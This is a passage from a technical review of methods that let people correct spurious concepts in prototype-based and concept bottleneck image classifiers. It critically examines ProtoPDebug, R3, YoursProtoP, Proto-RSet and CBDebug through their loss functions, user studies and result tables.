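Suppose the auklet has two prototypes, at squared distances of 0.01 and 0.50 from the forbidden blue square. With ε at 0.0001, their activations on the square are 4.61 and 1.10. The forgetting loss uses only the larger activation, so training pushes the first prototype away. If the second prototype later moves towards the square and its activation becomes the larger one, training pushes it away instead, so relearning the square with a different prototype no longer avoids the penalty.

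Taken alone, the remembering loss can favour identical prototypes that each mix two valid parts. Suppose a class has a valid head cut-out and a valid wing cut-out, 0.50 apart in squared distance, and one prototype exactly on each. The weakest pair, such as the head prototype with the wing cut-out, has an activation of 1.10. If both prototypes moved to the midpoint, every pair would have an activation of 2.20, which would lower the loss. This probably did little harm in the experiments, because Bontempelli and colleagues switched the loss off for the birds and gave it a weight of only 0.01 in the last round on X-rays.

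The forgetting loss uses similarity in the latent space to extend a reviewer's decision about one cut-out to other images. This saves the reviewer work, since rejecting one blue square covers all the others. But it also brings back the problems of similarity scores. If the network gives a pale sky and a gull's white belly similar feature vectors, rejecting the sky will push prototypes away from the belly as well. If it gives a sunset a very different vector than blue sky, a prototype can move from blue sky to sunset without penalty.

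### Planted squares and pixel masks

Bontempelli and colleagues tested ProtoPDebug on a known fault by adding a coloured square to the training photographs of three out of five bird species. Each of the three species had its own colour, the squares were in random positions, and the test photographs had none. They gave ProtoPDebug one cut-out of a square in each colour.

They compared it with IAIA-BL, a method that Barnett and colleagues developed for mammograms. IAIA-BL uses pixel masks, in which a person marks the relevant part of each image. For every image with a mask, it adds a penalty:

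mask penalty = Σ size of the map outside the mask + Σ size of the whole map

The first sum covers the prototypes of the image's own class, and the second covers the prototypes of all other classes, which shouldn't activate on the image at all. A mask applies to a single image, so a mask that excludes the square in one photograph gives no direct information about the square in the next.

The ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares and did poorly on the test photographs. ProtoPDebug matched a ProtoPNet trained on photographs without squares. With masks for three images, IAIA-BL did no better than the ordinary ProtoPNet. It improved with masks for more images, but didn't match the network trained without squares even with masks for all of them.

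The comparison seems fair to IAIA-BL in one respect, because Bontempelli and colleagues chose its penalty strength from four values based on its test-set results. But the planted fault suits ProtoPDebug, because all the squares for a species look the same and one cut-out represents them well, whereas branches or foliage vary from photograph to photograph. ProtoPDebug also sometimes learned a prototype of water, a natural background that nobody had forbidden.

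Two training choices limit what the experiments show. Bontempelli and colleagues kept the pre-trained feature layers fixed, so those layers could still detect the squares after the correction. They also turned off projection, the step that gives each prototype an exact source patch, because it moved prototypes back towards spurious concepts. A network whose explanations depend on projection might therefore lose part of the correction.

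### New backgrounds after the first correction

Natural backgrounds are a harder test. To find species that ProtoPNet recognises partly by their surroundings, Bontempelli and colleagues pasted birds onto the backgrounds of other species. They compared a network trained on whole photographs with one trained on the birds alone, and kept the 20 species on which the two networks differed most. They then applied ProtoPDebug to the five worst affected, with two prototypes per species.

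The reviewers were laypeople recruited online, with a new group of ten for each round. They looked at patches from each prototype's five most activated images and judged whether each patch covered part of the bird or almost only background. ProtoPDebug treated a patch as spurious when 80% of the reviewers chose background.

In the first round, prototypes matched branches for two of the species and sky for a third. The first correction removed most of these, but a prototype for the black-footed albatross then matched the sea. After the second correction, the reviewers accepted every prototype. A single round of review is not enough because new spurious concepts can appear after a correction. Several background features may predict the same species, and forbidding one makes the others more useful to the network.

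The next table shows F1 scores for the five species. Bontempelli and colleagues published a first version of the paper in 2022 without the lay reviewers, and the two versions give different results after correction.

| Species | ProtoPNet | Corrected, first version | Corrected, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
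| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The average rose in both versions, so the correction probably helps. But the two corrected averages differ by 0.07, which is more than the gain in the first version, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. For the flycatcher, it ranges from 0.02 to 0.26. The difference between the versions could come from the reviewers' verdicts, changes in the training, or chance.

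The reviewers took an average of 6 seconds per image and agreed with each other 96% of the time. Ten prototypes with five images each would take one person about 5 minutes per round. At the same speed, 2,000 prototypes would take about 17 hours per person per round, so a larger network needs automatic flags to determine which prototypes people should see first.

The high agreement shows that people can easily tell a bird from its background, which is all they were asked to do, but not that they would agree on which backgrounds are spurious. Bontempelli and colleagues had decided in advance to reject all backgrounds, although the sea could be a valid clue to an albatross for someone who photographs wild birds. People answering this question would also have accepted an artefact on the bird itself, such as a leg ring.

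### A correction for chest X-rays

The last test used chest X-rays to distinguish COVID-19 patients from people with no disease. The training set had 250 positive and 7,390 negative images. Classifiers trained on these images are known to rely on written marks and on traces of how each image was taken. The test images came from other collections, where these clues may not help identify the disease.

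Members of the laboratory reviewed the prototypes and rejected those with obvious faults, such as matches outside the body or on the arms. Over the rounds of correction, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

This is a large improvement from a very low starting point. The paper doesn't specify which F1 score this is, but for the planted squares it uses the macro F1, the average of the scores for each class. The test set has 597 positive and 1,147 negative images, so labelling every image positive would give a macro F1 of 0.26, and guessing at random would give about 0.49. The uncorrected network labelled too many images as positive. If 0.54 is also a macro F1, the corrected network was only slightly better than random guessing.

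The reviewers removed clues that no doctor would use, but removing them didn't train the network to recognize COVID-19 in the lungs. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that a medical expert could improve the network further by showing which parts of the lungs are relevant.

### Learning a score from people's ratings

ProtoPDebug needs new verdicts from people in every round. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2023) introduced R3, which collects ratings once and trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score any number of prototypes without more ratings from people.

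Li and colleagues collected ratings for 700 pairs, each consisting of a bird photograph and a prototype's activation map. Six people on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored each pair from 1 to 5, and the pair's rating was the average of their scores. Raters were instructed to base the score on how much of the highlighted area overlapped the bird. They could then add or subtract a point according to how characteristic the highlighted body part was.

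The reward model takes a photograph and an activation map and returns a reward r between 0 and 1. It learns from comparisons. For two rated examples a and b, the predicted probability that people rate a higher is

P(a above b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b))

With rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, this is about 60%. Comparisons make good use of a small sample, since 500 ratings give 124,750 possible pairs. Li and colleagues trained the model on about 49,000 pairs from 500 of the ratings and tested it on about 14,000 pairs from the other 200. In 90.09% of the test pairs, it correctly predicted which example people had rated higher.

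Li and colleagues left out pairs whose average ratings differed by less than 0.5, so the 90% figure excludes close calls. The 14,000 test pairs also reuse the same 200 ratings, so they are much weaker evidence than 14,000 separate judgements would be. They don't report how often the six raters disagreed.

R3 uses the rewards to change the prototypes in two ways. Reweighing moves a prototype with a fairly low reward by maximising

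Σ r(x, p) / (100 d² + 1)

where the sum runs over the training images x of the prototype's class, and d is the distance from prototype p to its nearest cell in x. Moving closer to a cell increases the sum most when the image has a high reward. A prototype that matches background in every image gets low rewards everywhere, so reweighing hardly changes it.

Reselection replaces the worst prototypes. For each one, it draws random patches from the class's training images until one gets a high enough average reward. It also replaces a prototype if its patch is identical to that of another prototype of the class. With ten prototypes per class, R3 replaced between 276 and 384 of the 2,000 prototypes and reweighed between 598 and 749.

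Finally, R3 retrains the whole network with ProtoPNet's original loss. The table shows the results on the birds, with ten prototypes per class.

| Convolutional network | Accuracy, ProtoPNet | Accuracy after changing prototypes | Accuracy after retraining | Reward, ProtoPNet | Reward after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.58% | 50.41% | 79.60% | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.73% | 58.11% | 80.21% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
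| ResNet-50 | 78.52% | 56.36% | 80.25% | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.64% | 54.67% | 80.42% | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.75% | 62.75% | 79.48% | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Accuracy fell sharply when the prototypes changed, because the rest of the network was still fitted to the old ones. Retraining restored it and made four of the five networks up to 2 points more accurate than before. Some of this gain could come from the additional training alone, since the table doesn't include an ordinary ProtoPNet trained for as long.

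The higher rewards are weak evidence that the prototypes improved, because R3 chose and adjusted the prototypes to raise those same rewards. The share of the strongest activation that falls on the bird, a more independent measure, rose from 73% to 87% on average, including a sixth network with five prototypes per class. But the raters' instructions were also based on overlap with the bird, so the two partly measure the same thing. Li and colleagues didn't ask new people to rate the corrected prototypes, which would be the best check.

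### What the reward model inherits from its raters

A reward model learns from the raters' instructions as well as their judgement. R3's raters scored prototypes by how much they overlapped the bird, so the model gives background a low reward even where it might be a reliable clue, and it could give a high reward to an artefact on the bird. Li and colleagues acknowledge that raters may penalise features such as texture and contrast, which can help the network even though people find them confusing.

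The raters also saw one photograph at a time, so a prototype that matches the head in one photograph and the wing in another can get a high rating for both, even though it mixes two concepts.

The ratings also don't discourage redundant prototypes. If people consider the head the most characteristic part of a bird, ten head prototypes can each get a top rating. Li and colleagues report that several prototypes with high rewards still ended up on the same part of the image. Reselection removes exact copies, but neighbouring patches of the same head count as different.

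A reward model trained on too few ratings can harm the network it is used to correct. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with smaller samples and measured the accuracy of all their networks combined, which was 82.92% before any correction.

| Ratings used | Accuracy of the reward model | Accuracy of the corrected networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.50% | 77.69% |
| 200 | 77.34% | 80.15% |
| 300 | 83.27% | 83.06% |
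| 400 | 88.67% | 84.03% |
| 500 | 90.09% | 84.37% |

With 100 or 200 ratings, the corrected networks were worse than the original ones, and 300 were needed to match them. The work also has to be repeated for each new subject. Li and colleagues had to train a new reward model for a dataset of cars, though the results were similar.

### Splitting a mixed prototype

If a prototype mixes two valid concepts, such as a bird's head and its wing, rejecting it discards both. YoursProtoP, by Michalski and colleagues, builds on PIP-Net and lets the user split the prototype instead.

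The method first searches for prototypes that seem mixed. It takes the patches that activate a prototype most and links any two with similar enough feature vectors. The prototype is a candidate if these patches form at least two groups in which every patch is linked to every other patch in the group. Candidates with the most dissimilar groups come first.

The user then decides whether the prototype is mixed and, if so, labels each patch as concept A, concept B or something else. YoursProtoP makes a copy of the prototype and trains only the original and the copy. With a₁ and a₂ as their activations, the loss for a patch is

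−log a₁ for concept A

−log a₂ for concept B

2 × (h(a₁) + h(a₂)) for patches that belong to other prototypes

where h(a) = max(0, −log(1 − a) − 0.1). The last line costs nothing while both activations stay below about 0.095, so it stops the two prototypes from taking over unrelated patches.

PIP-Net's softmax helps to separate the original prototype from its copy because it makes the activations of all prototypes on a patch sum to 1. If the original had an activation of 0.9 on a patch, it and its identical copy would each start at about 0.47. Raising one lowers the other, so training on a head patch labelled A also reduces the second prototype's activation on heads, without a separate penalty.

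Michalski and colleagues tested this with 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets. For each dataset, people reviewed the ten prototypes with the most dissimilar groups, and the network split these prototypes during the review.

| | Birds | Cars | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged mixed | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Split prototypes judged more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
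| Agreement between users on the labels | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Agreement between users and the automatic groups | 92% | 78% | 54% |
| Average time (minutes:seconds) | 6:09 | 9:45 | 7:58 |
| Average number of decisions | 120 | 113 | 95 |

People needed only 3 to 5 seconds per decision. The first row shows that the search finds prototypes that people also consider mixed, but it doesn't show how common such prototypes are, because people saw only the ten most extreme cases.

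For cats and dogs, users agreed on only half of the labels. If most labels were A or B, random answers would produce about the same agreement. Michalski and colleagues suggest that these prototypes contained more than two concepts, so people could reasonably divide them in different ways. Even so, users judged 80% of the results more consistent. They may have been satisfied because each split followed their own labels, or because they expected an improvement. The study did not include a random split for comparison. When several people use the same network, someone must decide whose division it should follow.

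The search also depends on the network's feature vectors, so it would miss a prototype like the earlier one for both the sun and the dog, whose vectors were identical. A user who noticed such a prototype still couldn't split it, because training changes only the prototype and its copy, and no values for these two could separate identical vectors.

Splitting ten of the bird prototypes by the automatic groups raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy unchanged at 84.3%. On a set of artificial birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased. A split can also create prototypes that partly repeat each other. On the artificial birds, splitting one mixed prototype produced one for a red wing together with a leg and another for a leg alone.

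## Removing a prototype and testing whether it was needed

When a reviewer finds nothing worth keeping in a prototype, the simplest correction is to set its weight in the last layer to zero. *PIP-Net* allows this, and *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) reports that people can correct the network's reasoning by disabling prototypes they don't want.

Removing a prototype can lower accuracy until the last layer is refitted, as with ProtoPNet's pruning rule, but refitting can also bring the prototype back. If the refit only penalises the prototype's weight, the weight will return whenever using the prototype lowers the loss by more than the penalty adds. Similarly, Bontempelli and colleagues consider iProto-TREX, a text classifier that lets users remove bad prototypes, prone to relearning rejected concepts because it has no loss that discourages this.

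*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Proto-RSet to avoid both problems. Proto-RSet calculates in advance which last layers fit the training images almost as well as the best one. When a reviewer rejects a prototype, it searches these layers for one that gives the prototype a weight of exactly zero. If there isn't one, it warns the reviewer that the network needs the prototype to fit the training images that well.

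### The set of near-optimal last layers

A Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose loss is below a chosen limit. Nobody can compute this set for a whole ProtoPNet, because the feature layers have too many interacting parameters. Donnelly and colleagues therefore fix the feature layers and prototypes of one trained network and vary only the last layer. They also connect each prototype only to its own class, so it has a single weight. With ten prototypes for each of 200 classes, this leaves 2,000 weights instead of 400,000.

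With everything else fixed, the loss has one lowest point, at weights w*. Near that point, a quadratic formula approximates it:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is a table of second derivatives. It describes how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from w*, both singly and in pairs. If θ is the highest loss allowed, the near-optimal weights are those that satisfy

(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2 (θ − loss(w*))

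These weights fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on w*. Donnelly and colleagues usually set θ 10% above the lowest loss.

The last layers that give a particular prototype zero weight form a plane. To remove the prototype, Proto-RSet intersects this plane with the ellipsoid of near-optimal last layers. The result is a smaller ellipsoid, so the reviewer can remove another prototype in the same way. If the plane and the ellipsoid don't intersect, every near-optimal last layer uses the prototype.

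### An example with two weights

Suppose prototypes A and B belong to the same class and have weights a and b. The best value for each weight is 1, the lowest loss is 0.50, and the limit is 0.55. If A and B mostly activate on the same photographs, the approximate loss might be

0.50 + 0.1(a − 1)² + 0.18(a − 1)(b − 1) + 0.1(b − 1)²

Because of the term with 0.18, lowering one weight while raising the other increases the loss only slightly. If A and B activate on different photographs, that term is zero.

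| a | b | Loss if they activate on the same photographs | Loss if they activate on different photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.519 | 0.681 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.880 | 0.700 |

Setting a to zero and changing nothing else pushes the loss above the limit in both cases. If the prototypes activate on the same photographs, raising b to 1.9 reverses most of that increase. On a graph of a against b, the near-optimal weights fill an ellipse, and the line a = 0 crosses it from b = 1.34 to b = 2.46. If the prototypes activate on different photographs, no value of b brings the loss below 0.600. The line a = 0 then misses the ellipse, so removing prototype A always puts the loss above the limit.

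With the same numbers, a penalty can be too small to keep a weight at zero. At a = 0 and b = 1.9, the loss initially falls by 0.038 for each unit of weight that A regains. If the penalty is only 0.02 per unit, refitting will restore A's weight to about 0.47.

Donnelly and colleagues report a real case where removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415, much as B's weight rises here, although they describe 415 as fairly different from 414. So, as with ProtoPShare's merges, a prototype that the network can do without isn't necessarily a duplicate.

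The last row of the table shows that the order of removal can matter. When A and B activate on the same photographs, the network needs only one of them. If A is a bird's head and B is a watermark, a reviewer who removes the head first will then get a warning that the network needs the watermark.

### Removing prototypes at random

Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on datasets of birds, cars and dogs, with six convolutional networks for each. Computing the set took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, one after another, and compared the results with four other methods:

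- setting the weights to zero
- setting them to zero, then refitting the last layer with a penalty on those weights
- strict removal, which deletes the prototypes and refits all the other weights
- further training with ProtoPDebug

Proto-RSet maintained or slightly raised test accuracy and took at most a few seconds per removal. Refitting with a penalty brought weights back, and their total size grew as Donnelly and colleagues tried to remove more prototypes.

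Strict removal is the closest alternative to Proto-RSet, because it also guarantees that the removed prototype has a weight of zero. The centre of Proto-RSet's smaller ellipsoid is an estimate of the weights that strict removal would find. The paper is inconsistent about how accurate strict removal was. The main text lists it as the only alternative that didn't lose accuracy, but a figure caption lists refitting with a penalty instead. If the main text is right, Proto-RSet's advantage over strict removal is speed. Strict removal could provide the same warning if the user checked whether the loss after refitting was above θ.

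Random removal is a fairly easy test because 100 removals in the bird networks take only one prototype from every two species on average, and these networks started with 8 to 16 per species. Proto-RSet's guarantee covers only the loss on the training images, not accuracy on new ones, and it relies on an approximation that becomes less reliable as the weights move further from w*.

### Planted squares and 31 reviewers

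In a user study, Donnelly and colleagues tested whether laypeople could use Proto-RSet to remove a planted artefact. They added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 of the 200 bird species, using a different colour for each species. Each square was a fifth of the photograph's width and height and was placed at random. The validation and test photographs had no squares. From the networks they trained, they chose one that did much better on the training photographs than on the validation photographs, a sign that it relied on the squares.

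The study's 31 participants, recruited on the website Prolific, had to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, they took 33.6 minutes and removed 80.8 prototypes (standard deviation 44.6). Donnelly and colleagues then had the other methods remove the same prototypes. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

| Method | Computing time in minutes | Change in validation accuracy, in points |
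|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Weights set to zero | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Weights set to zero, then refitted with a penalty | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

ProtoPDebug took about 45 times as long as Proto-RSet, even though its time covers a single correction and Proto-RSet's covers every update a participant made. ProtoPDebug had the best average accuracy, but the standard deviation was 10.4 points, so some of its networks must have been much worse than the original.

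Proto-RSet preserved accuracy but didn't improve it. The validation photographs had no squares, so a network that relied less on squares and more on birds should have classified them more accurately. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that Proto-RSet can only shift weight to other prototypes from the same network. As with the road signs, some of these may also respond to the squares, and those prototypes would still help classify the training photographs. The study therefore shows that laypeople can remove prototypes quickly with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the network got better at recognising birds.

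After one participant's corrections, Donnelly and colleagues counted the remaining prototypes whose box was mostly covered by a square. They found 7 in Proto-RSet's network and 21 in ProtoPDebug's. The participant hadn't marked any of the 7, so Proto-RSet had removed the ones it was asked to remove. The comparison covers only one participant, whom the researchers picked at random from those who had found all the clearest examples.

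### What the spread in removals can say about reviewers

Before the study, Donnelly and colleagues had identified 27 of the network's 1,509 prototypes as clearly showing squares. For each of these, the box and the three most similar training patches all focused entirely on a square. The average participant removed three times as many prototypes. The extra removals may have been justified, because the 27 were meant as a minimum, and other prototypes may show a square together with part of a bird.

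People with the same instructions made very different numbers of corrections (standard deviation 44.6). They may have had different standards for unclear cases, or some may have put in more effort. Participants had to find only three of the 27 to get paid. Four people earned a $10 bonus for finding all 27 within 30 minutes.

But the spread doesn't show how often reviewers agreed about a particular prototype. Two reviewers who each removed 80 might have chosen nearly the same ones or mostly different ones, and the paper doesn't report the overlap.

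The figures also exclude the least successful reviewers. Of the 51 people who finished, Donnelly and colleagues rejected 20, either for finding two or fewer of the 27 or for removing more than two prototypes that came from photographs without a square. Results from all 51 would probably have varied more. Researchers can screen reviewers this way only if they already know the artefact, so reviewers looking for an unknown one may do worse than the 31 who were kept.

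### A prototype the skin-lesion network couldn't lose

Donnelly and colleagues also corrected a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions from the HAM10000 collection into seven categories, some benign and some malignant. They judged that 10 of the network's 21 prototypes either didn't focus on the lesion or repeated another prototype. They describe this as a non-expert review.

Proto-RSet removed nine of the ten, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. A gain this small in one network could be due to chance, but the result suggests that 12 prototypes were enough.

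The plane for the tenth prototype did not intersect the ellipsoid, a warning that the network needed this prototype. To test the warning, Donnelly and colleagues removed the prototype by hand, computed a new set of near-optimal last layers, and repeated the other nine removals. Accuracy fell to 57.9% because the 11 remaining prototypes couldn't replace the tenth, so the warning was correct for this network.

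New prototypes could replace it, however. Donnelly and colleagues added 25 random patches from the training images as prototypes, then removed nine of these because they mostly showed background. With the other 16 in place, they could remove all ten of the original suspect prototypes. The final network had 27 prototypes and the same test accuracy as the original.

The user objected to the tenth prototype because it seemed to be a poor reason for a diagnosis, and accuracy on these photographs can't settle whether it was. The failed removal shows that the prototype carried information about the labels that the other 11 lacked. That information could have come from a real sign of disease or from an artefact, such as a ruler, that appears with one category throughout the collection. Donnelly and colleagues therefore go too far in presenting the failed removal as a case in which the data strongly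 contradict what the user wants.

Removing the tenth prototype may also have harmed performance because the network has so few prototypes. It has 21 for seven categories, an average of three each, and each prototype counts only towards its own category. Ten removals could therefore leave a category with no useful prototype, regardless of what the tenth one showed.

A dermatologist who considers the tenth prototype medically irrelevant should therefore still reject it, and treat the warning as a reason to look for new prototypes or more varied photographs. It would also be a mistake to reject a prototype only because the network works well without it, since its concept may be a valid sign of disease that happens to appear alongside another prototype.

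### Removing concepts from concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on concepts that people can understand, then predicts the label from those scores alone. Part-prototype networks fit this description if we count their prototypes as concepts. In other concept bottleneck models, the concepts are words or short phrases, such as "hooked beak", and a model like CLIP scores how well each one fits the image.

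Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, argue that removal alone can fail because the remaining concepts may still carry information from the removed ones, or because the model may have relied too much on what it lost. Their method, CBDebug, retrains the model on data in which the rejected concepts no longer predict the label so well. It has four steps:

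1. It records how strongly each rejected concept activates on every training image.
2. It gives each image a weight. To do this, it shuffles the labels among the images and trains a classifier to tell the shuffled pairs of activations and labels from the real ones. If the classifier gives a pair a probability p of being shuffled, the image's weight is p / (1 − p).
3. It adds examples of the rejected concepts to some images without changing their labels, mainly to images with low weights.
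4. It retrains the model on the altered images, using the weights.

The second step works because shuffling breaks the link between the concept and the label. An unusual combination, such as a seabird in a forest, looks more like a shuffled pair than a real one. If p is 0.8 for that image, its weight is 4, while a typical image with a p of 0.2 has a weight of 0.25.

Enouen and Galhotra give the average weights for one reviewer's corrections on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water, with an average weight of 0.6, and only 56 on land, with an average weight of 7.1. Reweighting raises the effective share of waterbirds on land from 5% to about 39%, but lowers the share of landbirds on land only from 95% to about 88%. The background therefore still predicts the label, though much less well.

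Six computer science students reviewed the concepts of two models, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM, which uses text concepts. Each student did this for Waterbirds and for MetaShift, a set of photos of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and background that the model handles worst.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
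|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | not applicable | not applicable |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net a little but harmed Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that Post-hoc CBM, with only about 10 to 30 concepts, had fewer others to rely on than PIP-Net, which had 100 to 200. The skin-lesion network, with 21 prototypes, may have had the same problem.

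Similar shortcuts returned after ordinary retraining. In Post-hoc CBM, the leading concepts for waterbirds included "harbor" and "lake" before retraining and "water" afterward. For landbirds, "bamboo" appeared after "forest" and "tree" were gone. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) offers a faster way to remove concepts by estimating the retrained model instead of retraining. If the estimate is good, similar shortcuts should return with this method too.

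CBDebug had the best worst-group accuracy in all four columns, but the results for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Reweighting alone did slightly better there, at 55.6%. Enouen and Galhotra didn't test Proto-RSet, which adjusts the other weights after a removal, so we can't tell how much of CBDebug's advantage would remain against it. CBDebug also treats a rejected concept as spurious for every class, so it can't handle a concept that is sound for one class and spurious for another.

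Unlike the study with the coloured squares, this one reports how often reviewers agreed. Two students reviewed each trained model. For PIP-Net, they agreed on 97.9% of the concepts on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift, but for Post-hoc CBM they agreed on only 51.4% and 44.8%. Post-hoc CBM names its concepts in words, but reviewers can evidently still disagree about whether a named concept is a proper reason for the label.

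In a further test, a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, replaced the human reviewers. In one dataset, CelebA, the task is to tell blonde from dark hair, and the shortcut is the person's gender. The original Post-hoc CBM relied on the concept "female face" for blonde hair and "male face" for dark hair. CBDebug removed both from the leading concepts and raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. A reviewer who looked only at average accuracy could have concluded that the model needed the two concepts.
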